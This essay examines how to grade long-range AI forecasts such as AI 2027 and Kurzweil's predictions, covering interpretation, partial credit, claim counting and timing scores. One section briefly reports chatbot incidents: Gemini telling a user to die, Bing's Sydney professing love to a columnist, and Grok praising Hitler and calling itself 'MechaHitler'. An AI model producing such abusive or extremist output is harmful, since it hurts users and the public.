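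This is a fair reading. The sentence begins with autonomy and then mentions the messaging services as an illustration, so a neutral reader would probably also treat autonomy as the main point. The prediction could still have failed on this reading if the AIs had kept needing instructions at every step. The grading was even a little strict about the Slack detail, because the original sentence didn't specify how many people would use it.

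It is harder to know whether they would have graded by the spirit of the prediction if doing so had lowered their score. Suppose office workers had sent large numbers of Slack requests to AIs that still needed constant supervision. A grader who goes by the spirit would have to call this a miss, even though the detail about Slack was right. A simple precaution is to grade autonomy and messaging as separate claims, so that a correct prediction about one doesn't obscure an error about the other.

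The cited evidence only weakly supports this reading of the passage. It is an announcement that Claude Code had passed $500 million in annualized revenue, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. The announcement shows that the product was popular, but a mere assistant could be just as popular.

They were more generous to a sentence about AI models being "frequently updated". They agreed with it because several of OpenAI's models were probably continuations of the same base model, and because companies were releasing models more often. One reader, who commented that they had never specified what "frequently" meant, had imagined retraining every day or week to keep the model up to date with the news, and gave the prediction a B− to B. The authors' reading is closer to the text, which mentions training on additional data and patching weaknesses but no daily schedule. But the reader's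 grade shows how hard it is to know which reading a neutral person would choose, and on the authors' reading the prediction could hardly have failed unless companies had slowed their releases.

### An exception written in advance

The late-2025 chapter predicted that, in real use, there would no longer be "any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024". Its examples from those years were Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

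Lifland and Kokotajlo called this a potential counterexample and agreed that it was as extreme as the earlier incidents. But they had written in a footnote to the scenario that the earlier incidents were interesting because they didn't seem to result from users "prompting or otherwise encouraging" the AIs, and that people would still be able to get AIs to say all sorts of things in 2025 if they tried. Grok's behavior was partly prompted and partly autonomous, so they found it unclear how much it should count.

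The exception itself is legitimate because the authors published it before they could have known they would need it, and a completely unprompted outburst would still have refuted the prediction. Like any exception, it could only help their score, since it reduces the number of possible counterexamples, but readers could take that into account from the start.

Their use of the footnote is more doubtful, because it doesn't cover mixed cases. A prediction that there will be no incidents fails after a single one, so if Grok produced even one extreme post without encouragement, the prediction was wrong. If users had encouraged all of the posts to some extent, a neutral reader might ask whether the earlier incidents were any more spontaneous. Sydney declared its love for a New York Times columnist after he had asked about its "shadow self". If that was spontaneous enough to set the standard, MechaHitler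 was probably spontaneous enough to count, and "miss" would be a fairer grade than "unclear".

### Correcting one's own mistakes

Authors sometimes discover after publication that they printed the wrong prediction. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates the 80% time horizon, which is the length of programming task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland and Kokotajlo shared a graph of how this horizon would grow if events went at the speed of *AI 2027*, but the graph contained an error.

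The real time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve on the graph. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the forecasters' April 2025 model, chosen from those in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. In the story, that milestone comes 23 months after publication. If it depended only on the time horizon's growth, it would take 35 months at the slower pace and 22 at the faster one.

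People who saw the graph in 2025 would reasonably have taken it as the prediction, so 0.66 is the grade for what the authors told the public. The 1.04 is evidence of how good their model was, so it is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model's next forecast. It is like the 57% for the urn, a better estimate than the one the forecaster gave.

Both comparisons could have gone against the forecast, so both are real tests of it. Authors may still look harder for errors in graphs that make them look bad. Lifland and Kokotajlo mostly dealt with this by publishing both figures and calling the graph an error, though they put the more favorable figure first. The 1.04 figure also includes an adjustment for a new version of METR's set of tasks. Such an adjustment is necessary when the tasks change, but it is another choice made by people who can see the result.

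*AI 2027* made a similar mistake about uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the software side of AI research. Its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it was published before METR reported a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. By the end of 2025, the authors thought uplift had only just reached the scenario's starting level, so they graded it as behind pace.

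In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project noted that uplift had made significant progress during 2025 and that the scenario was arguably being graded "unfairly harshly", but it did not change the grade in the report. It published a corrected comparison for time horizons, which improved its grade, but not one for uplift, which would also have improved it. This is inconsistent, but a self-serving grader would have published both.

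### Where the authors marked themselves down

Other parts of the grading help to answer whether Lifland and Kokotajlo would accept a reading that hurt them. They had predicted a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, starting from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, which is only about a fifth of the predicted gain. They called this surprisingly slow and didn't plead that "mid-2025" was a loose term. (It wouldn't have saved them, since the best score at the end of the year was 81%.)

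In the story, the leading AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI had reached it by October. Many forecasters would have called the prediction right but a few months off, a defense Tetlock labeled "off on timing". The authors judged the actual growth to be well behind pace, because OpenAI was worth $300 billion when they published and in the story the rise took only about two months.

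The forecasters also treated a remark in parentheses as a prediction. When they introduced OpenBrain, they wrote that they imagined its competitors to be three to nine months behind. They could have dismissed this as scene-setting, but they later wrote that the race seemed closer than they had predicted, with a lead of more like zero to two months. A reader asked how they could grade the prediction without naming the leading company. This is a good question, though a gap of zero would contradict the scenario whichever company they named.

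Finally, they took little credit for a long passage about how companies train AI models and write specifications for their behavior. They noted that it was already true when they published and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one." All this makes it more believable that they would have followed the spirit of the passage about coding agents even if doing so had counted against them, but we still don't know how a neutral reader would mark MechaHitler.

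### Blaming the measure

When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again later in 2026, the largest error concerned public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The scenario had predicted a rise, but the survey used to measure salience showed no increase. The team wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI did seem much more salient than it had a year earlier.

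They may well be right, since a survey can miss a real change if it asks the wrong question. But they raised this doubt after the survey had contradicted their prediction, and it's hard to imagine them questioning it if it had shown a sharp rise. Their alternative standard, that AI seems more salient, would be easy to meet in any year when AI was in the news. A neutral reader who had agreed in advance to use the survey would have no reason to drop it now.

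The forecasters kept the measure. They reported the error and questioned the measure in the same paragraph, which is about as much as they can fairly do. If they want a better measure, they can name one for the following year and still use the old one to grade this year.

The team also removed old predictions from the evaluation, including some that had gone badly, about benchmark scores in mid-2025. This makes sense if the aim is to find out how fast AI is progressing now, but it means that anyone who compares the new overall pace with the one from February is partly comparing two different lists of predictions.

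### A sympathetic outsider

People who didn't write a scenario can also read it generously. Staff at the forecasting company FutureSearch contributed the most cautious estimates to the timelines forecast published with *AI 2027*. A year later, in April 2026, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and real events.

In the May 2027 chapter, "AI safety sympathizers" at OpenBrain are "sidelined or fired" because they might become whistleblowers. FutureSearch compared this with events of February 2026. After Anthropic refused to drop certain restrictions on the military's use of its AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies connected to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A federal judge later blocked the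 designation. FutureSearch acknowledged that the story describes individuals losing their positions inside a company, whereas the government blacklisted a whole company, but thought the political logic was similar because people in power were treating a commitment to safety as disloyalty.

This reading does badly on all four questions. In the text, the victims are employees, the fear is of leaks, and the date is more than a year later. A neutral reader asked in 2025 what the line predicted would hardly have mentioned government contracts. It is also hard to say what could have counted as a miss, since any powerful person's hostility toward anyone concerned about AI safety would fit the same political logic.

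The blacklisting could equally count against the scenario. In the early-2026 chapter, the Department of Defense is giving more and more work directly to OpenBrain. FutureSearch first matched this with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. After Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon collapsed, FutureSearch observed that OpenAI, which had accepted the terms Anthropic refused, was more like OpenBrain. It returned to Anthropic for later parallels about hacking and secrecy. If a grader can choose a different real company to match OpenBrain in each sentence, the story has several chances to be right each time.

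FutureSearch said it couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they were, and it didn't present its comparisons as a score. It counted China's apparent quietness over the past year as evidence against China's large role in the story. It moved its own forecast for superhuman coders only slightly, from 2032 to 2031. But it treated a loose resemblance as evidence when it said that the conflict between the government and AI companies had raised its probability for later parts of the story.

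A much better match is AI 2027's prediction that the training which teaches OpenBrain's model to code and browse the web would "also make it a good hacker". In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. AI 2027 had described the same cause and effect a year earlier, and the prediction could have been wrong, since Anthropic could have found that hacking required special training. The timing was a few months off, but the wording fits the event without reinterpretation.

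FutureSearch then compared Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the public with a line from the January 2027 chapter: "Model kept internal; knowledge limited to elite silo". But Anthropic gave about forty organizations access to the model and published an account of what it could do. The line was therefore wrong about who would know about the model and mostly wrong about who would have it.

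## How do counting rules and partial credit change a score?

After a grader has interpreted and marked each claim, several reasonable ways of combining the marks into a score give very different results.

### One tally, four percentages

A reader with no connection to the AI Futures Project tracked 53 claims from *AI 2027* for about a year and published a tally in April 2026. The reader listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

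| What counts as a success | Claims left out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | None | 14/53 = 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | None | 27/53 = 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | Not yet testable | 27/44 = 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | Not yet testable, emerging | 27/31 = 87% |

The reader reported the 51%. The 26% is too harsh, because it counts a claim about late 2027 as a failure in April 2026. The 51% is also too harsh, though less so, because it counts the nine untestable claims as failures. Leaving them out is fair if they are untestable only because of their dates, since the dates don't depend on how well the forecast is doing.

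Leaving out the emerging claims is much harder to defend. The reader moved a claim beyond "emerging" only on explicit evidence, and failures tend to produce less evidence than successes. If ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington, newspapers will report it, but few will report that no such protest took place. A grader who drops every claim without clear evidence will probably drop more failures than successes, so the 87% is likely too high.

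Ten of the 27 successes counted in the 61% are only on track, so the figure is higher than the share of claims that came true. None of the six categories means "wrong", so the worst mark a claim can get is "behind", even if its date has passed.

The 51% measures something different from Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, although the reader thought the two figures roughly agreed. The 51% is the share of claims on schedule. If everything in the story happened at exactly 65% of the predicted speed, every dated claim would be late, and that share would be zero.

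Claims that come true early create a subtler bias. An event predicted for 2027 can count as a success in 2026 if it has already happened, but it can't yet count as a failure if it hasn't. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found this problem in question sets that researchers use to test AI forecasters (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025). At least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and 10% in another, could only have had one answer by the time the researchers used them. They propose grading only questions for which every possible answer can already be checked. In the tally of 53 claims, removing the three that are ahead of schedule lowers the score only from 61% to 59% (24 of 41), but the bias would be larger for a story with more of its dates still to come.

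### How many claims are in a sentence?

The total of 53 depends on where someone decided one claim ends and the next begins. The same issue arises in a study by the research company Arb, which graded hundreds of nonfiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the study to learn how well past thinkers had predicted the distant future, and he described the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022).

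In 1986, Clarke predicted that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would be working as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors, "cybernetic companions" and astronauts. In its grading sheet, Arb scored at least five of these jobs separately, marking four right and the companions wrong, which gave Clarke 80% on those five. If Arb had graded the sentence as one claim, the error about companions would have made it false, or at best a near miss.

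Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued over a similar case. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, and wondered why Kurzweil should get a point for something so trivial.

Another commenter replied that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so a grader should mark them separately. "A, because B" is different, since the claim about A depends on B. A third reader objected that the sentence about local roads only clarifies the one before it, because saying that intelligent roads are mainly for long journeys already implies that most local roads are ordinary.

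This objection seems right, because splitting the prediction gives Kurzweil 50% for being right about the roads that hadn't changed and wrong about those he expected to change. A grader could still split the prediction but, as one commenter suggested, give more weight to the claim about intelligent roads because it was much more ambitious.

The number of claims can vary even when the same grader reads the same text. Before he graded Kokotajlo's 2021 story, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organization Sage tried to automate Arb's method. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. The model listed between 6 and 17, even though he used settings that should have kept the answers nearly constant. A later model, o1, listed 12 to 17. Arb had found 14, and Spicer suspected that the AI missed two of these, about a space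 station and a return to the moon, because it merged them with other claims about space.

Splitting predictions inconsistently can raise an author's score considerably. Suppose a book contains ten groups of four statements, and the last three statements in each group can be true only if the first is. Every statement in five of the groups turns out true, and every statement in the other five turns out false. One commenter on the Kurzweil results suggested that an author might count each successful group as four correct predictions and each failed group as one mistake. That gives 20 hits and 5 misses, or 80%. Counting consistently, by group or by statement, gives 50%.

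### One error counted many times

Predictions that depend on the same thing tend to succeed or fail together, even if they appear in different chapters. A forecaster could predict once that computer chips will keep improving, or make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and the programs that run on them. Another commenter on Kurzweil gave an extreme example: a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes.

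*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* calculates how much evidence predictions about correlated events provide. If *m* events always have the same outcome, they provide no more evidence than one event. If they fall into separate blocks of *b* events, and the events within each block always match, they count as *m*/*b* observations.

Correlation between claims greatly affects the margin of error for the *AI 2027* tally. If its 44 testable claims were independent, a score of 61% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If they came in blocks of four that were right or wrong together, there would be only 11 independent observations, and the margin would be about 29 points. Real claims are rarely linked so neatly, but the overall speed of AI progress is an obvious common influence on a scenario's claims. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, takes its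 questions from many different fields, but still acknowledges that correlated questions might lead to overconfidence about which model was better.

Correlation also affects the score itself when one topic has more claims than its importance deserves. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded were about computing power, so they averaged the results by category. This gave a slower pace than averaging all fifteen directly. The choice was less flattering but sensible, because computing power shouldn't count for more just because more of the predictions are about it.

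### What is a partial worth?

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, offers a simpler case than a scenario. Each edition ends with about ten separate predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Between 2018 and 2025 the team made 69 predictions that it has since graded, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. If each partial is worth *w*, the score is

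(hits + *w* × partials) / total

The score is 48% if partials get no credit and 57% if they get half credit. The team publishes both. The choice makes a modest difference over the whole record but matters much more when comparing the two latest sets of predictions.

| Predictions | Hits, partials, misses | Partials worth 0 | Worth ½ | Worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 33, 13, 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
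| Made in 2024 | 5, 2, 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Made in 2025 | 2, 5, 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The team's 2025 predictions scored far worse than its 2024 predictions when only full hits counted, but just as well when partial hits counted as hits too.

The team defined a partial as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". For example, the event might have been larger or smaller than predicted, or a different company might have carried out the predicted trend. This is a reasonable category, and some verdicts fit it well. The team had predicted that a Google breakthrough in quantum computing would lead to at least five startups in quantum machine learning. The breakthrough came, but the team found only about four.

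Other verdicts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) don't fit the definition. The prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate got a partial because it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". The prediction that regulators would investigate a generative AI media company over the 2024 US election also got a partial, because there was "still time". The prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model hadn't come true yet either, but the team marked it a miss and suggested giving it another year.

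The team was also generous with some full hits. It had predicted that a small image-recognition model would match a record accuracy of 90.88%. The best candidate reached 89.53%, which seems to fit the definition of a partial hit, but the team counted it as a full one. It also gave a full hit to a prediction about AI agents surpassing human performance in complex games, explaining only that two systems had made "progress in this direction".

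If both became partials, the strict score would fall from 48% to 45%, while the score with half credit would fall only from 57% to 56%. This is an argument for half credit, since it reduces the effect of a doubtful decision between a hit and a partial from a whole point to half a point. The disadvantage is that decisions between a partial and a miss then also affect the score.

Half credit is also fair to predictions that join two claims. If claims A and B are independent and each has a 60% chance of coming true, both will come true 36% of the time and exactly one will 48% of the time. With half credit for getting one right, the expected score is 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.60, which is also the expected average score per prediction if the forecaster had listed them separately.

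Giving half credit for partial hits can reward vague wording. Suppose a forecaster can phrase a prediction in two ways. The precise version has a 45% chance of being a hit and is otherwise a miss. The loose version has a 25% chance of being a hit, a 60% chance of being a partial hit, and a 15% chance of being a miss. Under the strict rule, which counts only full hits, the precise version has the higher expected score, 45% against 25%. With half credit, the loose version has the higher expected score, 55% against 45%.

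The problem is worse if a grader gives half credit to claims that nobody can resolve. Arb gave 2 points for "unambiguously right", 0 for "unambiguously wrong", and 1 for "ambiguous or near miss". Clarke's prediction that television would remain the greatest source of "lowest-common-denominator programming" got 1 point, with a note that the word "programming" made it essentially unfalsifiable. A writer whose every prediction was too ambiguous to grade would have averaged 1.00 points per prediction, more than Asimov's 0.82.

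A better rule would give half credit only for near misses and report undecidable claims separately. Readers should know if half of an author's claims are undecidable, which an average score doesn't show.

For numerical predictions, a grader who has the forecasters' probabilities can do better than giving half credit. *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation* describes strictly proper scoring rules that account for how far a forecast was from the outcome. A simple rule of this kind applies the Brier score at each of several thresholds, one of which might be whether an AI scores below 75% on a test.

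| | Below 75% | 75% to 85% | Above 85% | Average over both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer forecast | 20% | 70% | 10% | (0.64 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.325 |
| Farther forecast | 20% | 10% | 70% | (0.64 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.565 |

Both forecasters would get the same log score, since each gave the actual result a 20% chance. The threshold rule gives the nearer forecast a better (lower) score, and no grader has to decide what counts as near. But it requires probabilities for the whole range, which scenarios rarely include.

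### Giving harder claims more weight

Two authors can have the same hit rate even if one made bold predictions and the other made safe ones. Karnofsky judged that Asimov had been right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time, but he thought the gap in quality was larger than the gap in hit rates. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions seemed obvious, such as that there would be no time travel.

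Arb therefore rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known |
| 2 | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Speculative but on trend |
| 4 | Above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Multiplying this by the correctness mark gives a score that Arb called "smartness". On the scale Spicer used, it runs from 0 to 10. (Arb's sheet divides it by ten.)

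In February 2025, Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* applied the same scheme to the chapters of Kokotajlo's 2021 story that cover 2022 to 2024. Spicer listed everything he could reasonably call a meaningful prediction, including "the hype is building".

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Full hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% | 83% |
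| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% | 56% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% | 67% |

Spicer's totals row has 8 predictions in the middle column and 6 wrong, which doesn't match his yearly figures. A reader who noticed this concluded that there must have been 37 predictions, but the yearly figures add up to the 35 that Spicer printed. Elsewhere in the post he gives the number as 33, which is what the totals row adds up to. So the error may be in the yearly figures, in which case 58% of the predictions were right.

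He reported an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2 and an average smartness of 3.37, but the yearly figures imply an average correctness of 1.34. Even with these discrepancies, Kokotajlo got more than half of his claims fully right and did worse as the years went on.

The marks are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relying mostly on intuition and occasionally on a quick search. He changed several correctness marks after hearing from Lifland, who hadn't reviewed them all carefully. Spicer was especially impressed by the prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ FLOPs. He first cited as evidence a model that had used less than a tenth of this, then switched to Grok-2, at 3×10²⁵, after a reader suggested it.

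Spicer compared Kokotajlo's scores with Asimov's averages of 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, but called the comparison somewhat unfair. Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo at most about three. The two sets of predictions were also graded by different people.

Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned points, with fully correct claims counting twice as much as partly correct ones. The result is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. Kokotajlo was right more often, but by these ratings his successful predictions were somewhat easier. Every claim of his that Spicer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so his failures weren't on easy claims.

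Multiplying correctness by difficulty has some odd effects. A wrong prediction scores 0 whether it was a wild guess or a mistake about common knowledge. A prediction with a difficulty of 5 that nobody can resolve scores 5, while one that matches expert consensus and is clearly right scores only 4. The rule can also reward gambling, since a prediction with a difficulty of 5 and a 25% chance of coming true has an expected score of 2.5, while stating something everyone already knows always scores 2.

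Graders also have to judge difficulty after they know what happened, when a correct prediction may look more obvious than it was. Karnofsky had cited one of Clarke's predictions as a difficult one, but Arb later lowered its difficulty rating to 3, a change he disagreed with.

Spicer also asked OpenAI's o3-mini, a small AI model from January 2025, to do the grading. It listed 29 predictions, of which he thought 23 were valid, including two he had missed. It had more trouble marking them for correctness. On a scale of 0 to 2, its marks for 2022 and 2023 differed from his by an average of 0.75. Going by his yearly figures, marking every claim "ambiguous" would have done about as well, with an average difference of 0.74, and marking every claim "right" would have done better, at 0.47. The model couldn't search the web, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current AI would do.

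It is possible to estimate difficulty without relying on a grader's intuition. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula that *ForecastBench* used for its official ranking until March 2026, when a rescaled version replaced it:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Suppose the average difficulty is 0.15. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 on a hard question, with a difficulty of 0.30, gets an adjusted score of 0.05. Someone with a Brier score of 0.04 on an easy question, with a difficulty of 0.02, gets 0.17, which is worse. The adjustment doesn't depend on the forecaster's answer, so forecasters have the same incentive to be honest as before. But to use this on a scenario, a grader would need probabilities from the scenario's author and an independent estimate of how hard each claim had been.

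### What would someone else have scored?

A hit rate should be compared with a baseline, and 50% is usually the wrong one, as the State of AI team points out about its own record. Most of its predictions are about unusual events, such as a particular company crossing a particular threshold within a year. Someone who guessed at random that such events would happen would be right much less than half the time, but could be right most of the time by always predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

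Some of the team's own hits are of this safer kind. It predicted that challengers wouldn't meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position, and that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments. It also predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, a year in which the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. Removing these three would lower the strict score only from 48% to 45%, though the effect would be larger in a shorter list.

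A scenario can contain many claims that were already true when it was published, because a story needs background. One example is the passage in *AI 2027* about training and model specifications. If a grader split that passage into ten claims and added them to the 44 testable ones in the reader's tally, the score would rise from 61% to 69%, even though *AI 2027* had predicted nothing more.

After excluding claims that were already true when the forecast was made, a grader still has to choose a baseline for what an informed person would have expected. That choice can determine whether a forecaster looks good at all. *Mind the Baseline*, which compared ten baseline methods for COVID-19 and influenza forecasts, found that the choice greatly affected how the forecasts rated.

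How prescient Kokotajlo's 2021 story seems depends on whom he is compared with. Thane (2025), a LessWrong user, found it surprisingly prescient but thought that *AI 2027* read like the default expectation in well-informed circles. Thane wondered whether someone equally well informed in 2021 would have found the earlier story just as ordinary. Kokotajlo replied that its predictions "weren't as wild to insiders as they were to everyone else", and that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the story seemed about right.

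This suggests that some claims with a difficulty of 4 for the general public might have been a 2 for people at OpenAI. Beating the public would still show that Kokotajlo was worth listening to in 2021, but not that he could forecast better than other insiders, which is what someone choosing between his forecasts and theirs would want to know.

The best baseline would be forecasts that other people made at the time. One commenter on the Kurzweil results remembered reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the book. Those notes could be used to check whether Kurzweil did better than an interested teenager at judging the same list. But this comparison wouldn't count Kurzweil's thinking of the predictions, which another commenter thought was probably much of the work.

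## How should a prediction that comes true early or late be scored?

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI had reached it by October. Graders would score this as a hit if they checked only whether the event happened, or as a miss if they checked only the date. Neither score shows that the event came about four months late, which is a large error for a prediction made only two months ahead.

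Graders have four main ways to deal with timing. They can hold a prediction to its deadline, allow a window around the date, calculate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, or score the probabilities a forecaster gave to every possible date.

### Deadlines and windows

A strict deadline leaves forecasters the least room for excuses. It also works well for predictions with stated probabilities, because "will this happen by the end of August?" has a yes or no answer and can be scored with the Brier score. But it treats a prediction that comes true just after the deadline the same as one that was never close.

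For example, the scenario's authors forecast that AI agents would score 65% in mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post that took the deadline to be August, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September and another system scored 70% on 3 October, both on a revised version of the test. A strict grader would mark the forecast false, just as they would if the best score had stayed at 38%, its level when the scenario came out.

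A grader can forgive small timing errors by using a tolerance window, as Armstrong did when he allowed Kurzweil two extra years. The right width depends on how far ahead the prediction was made. A one-month error is a quarter of the wait for an event four months away, but hardly matters for one ten years away. A grader could therefore allow a fixed share of the wait, such as 25%, which gives one month for a prediction four months ahead and about five months for one 21 months ahead.

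A wider window makes a prediction more likely to come true by chance. If large protests of some kind happen in 5% of months, a three-month window will contain at least one 14% of the time, and a thirteen-month window 49% of the time.

Extra time can also let in events unrelated to the forecaster's reasoning. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would be remote by 2019. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the pandemic turned both predictions from false to true in 2020. Armstrong had told his assessors to judge the world as it was in 2019, so neither prediction benefited, but a one-year window would have counted both as correct.

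### The double penalty

Meteorologists have worked on a similar problem with forecasts that get the location wrong rather than the timing. Suppose a detailed computer forecast shows a band of heavy rain in the right shape but 30 kilometers too far east. A point-by-point comparison with the actual weather penalizes it twice, once where it wrongly showed rain and again where it missed the rain. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that showed no rain at all gets only the second penalty, so this method makes vague forecasts look better than useful ones.

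A dated story has the same problem if a grader checks it month by month. Suppose one forecaster says that an event will happen in June, another says that it won't happen at all that year, and it happens in July. The first forecaster is wrong about two months, June and July, while the second is wrong only about July.

In 2008, Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean of the UK's Met Office published a remedy that compares neighborhoods instead of points. To apply it to time, the grader takes each month together with the ones before and after it, finds the fraction of those three months in which the forecaster expected the event and the fraction in which it happened, and squares the difference. The forecaster who said June is off by a third in two of these three-month windows, and the one who said never is off by a third in three.

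| Forecast (the event happens in July) | Average error, single months | Average error, three-month windows |
|---|---|---|
| June | 2/12 = 0.167 | 0.019 |
| Never | 1/12 = 0.083 | 0.028 |

Now the forecaster who was a month off gets the better score. If the event had happened in August, the June forecast would have scored 0.037 and lost again, so the result still depends on the width of the window. Meteorologists therefore repeat the calculation at several widths and report the smallest at which the forecast becomes useful. A grader could do the same for a scenario and report, say, that its dates are useful to within six months. That would be more informative than a hit rate, and the grader wouldn't have to pick a single width.

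### The February 2026 grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo had a different purpose. They wanted to use the errors in their dates to improve their next forecast, and described a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete story of how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
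4. Adjust the forecast to be faster or slower by the same amount.

The number from the third step is the pace multiplier. For a dated event, a grader can calculate it as

pace = time from the start to the event in the story / time from the start to the event in reality

For a quantity such as a test score, the grader can instead calculate a pace by dividing the actual gain by the gain predicted for the same period. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

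Counting in whole months from April 2025, the valuation was predicted to take two months and took six, so the pace was 2/6, or 0.33. Counting in days from 3 April to early October, the pace was 0.40 if "June" means the middle of the month and 0.48 if it means the end. Lifland later gave the team's own figure as 44%. Because the predicted wait was so short, moving the predicted date by two weeks changes the result a good deal.

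The authors graded 15 numerical predictions against the state of the world at the end of 2025.

| Measure | In the story | In reality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Well behind |
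| Speedup of AI software research from using AI | Rising during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where they had put it for the start of the story | Behind |
| Computing power | Seven predictions | Wide uncertainty about the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The pace was 2.5/13, or about 0.19, on SWE-bench Verified and either 0.66 or 1.04 on the disputed graph of time horizons. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the scenario's descriptive passages were on pace.

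The headline figure was roughly 65%. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether the average was a mean or a median. Treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher largely because of the seven predictions about computing power. If those seven had averaged 100%, for instance, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% for an overall mean of 75%.

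The fourth step stretches the story's timeline to match the measured pace. An event 21 months after publication, in January 2027, moves to 21 / 0.65 = 32 months after publication, in December 2027. The story's "takeoff", from fully automated coding to superintelligence, fills all of 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would take about a year and a half instead of a year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors didn't expect the measured pace to hold, though. They allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

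### What the multiplier depends on

Pace is measured from a starting point, and the grading went wrong where that starting point was a guess. When the authors published the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Suppose they had put the speedup at 1.3 and expected it to reach 1.5 by the end of the year, but later learned that it had started at 1.1 and reached 1.3. The gain of 0.2 matches their prediction, so the pace is 1 when measured from the corrected starting point, but it is 0 when measured from the original one, because the speedup never rose above 1.3.

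Something close to this happened in the February grading, when the pace for research speedup came out at only about 17%. Kokotajlo later explained that the line had roughly the expected slope but sat lower on the graph. These two descriptions lead to very different forecasts. A pace of 17% would stretch a 21-month wait for an event to more than ten years, putting it in 2035. If reality is following the same line about nine months late, the event arrives in the autumn of 2027. The AI Futures Project conceded later in 2026 that "pace" was a less natural description of this measure than of the others.

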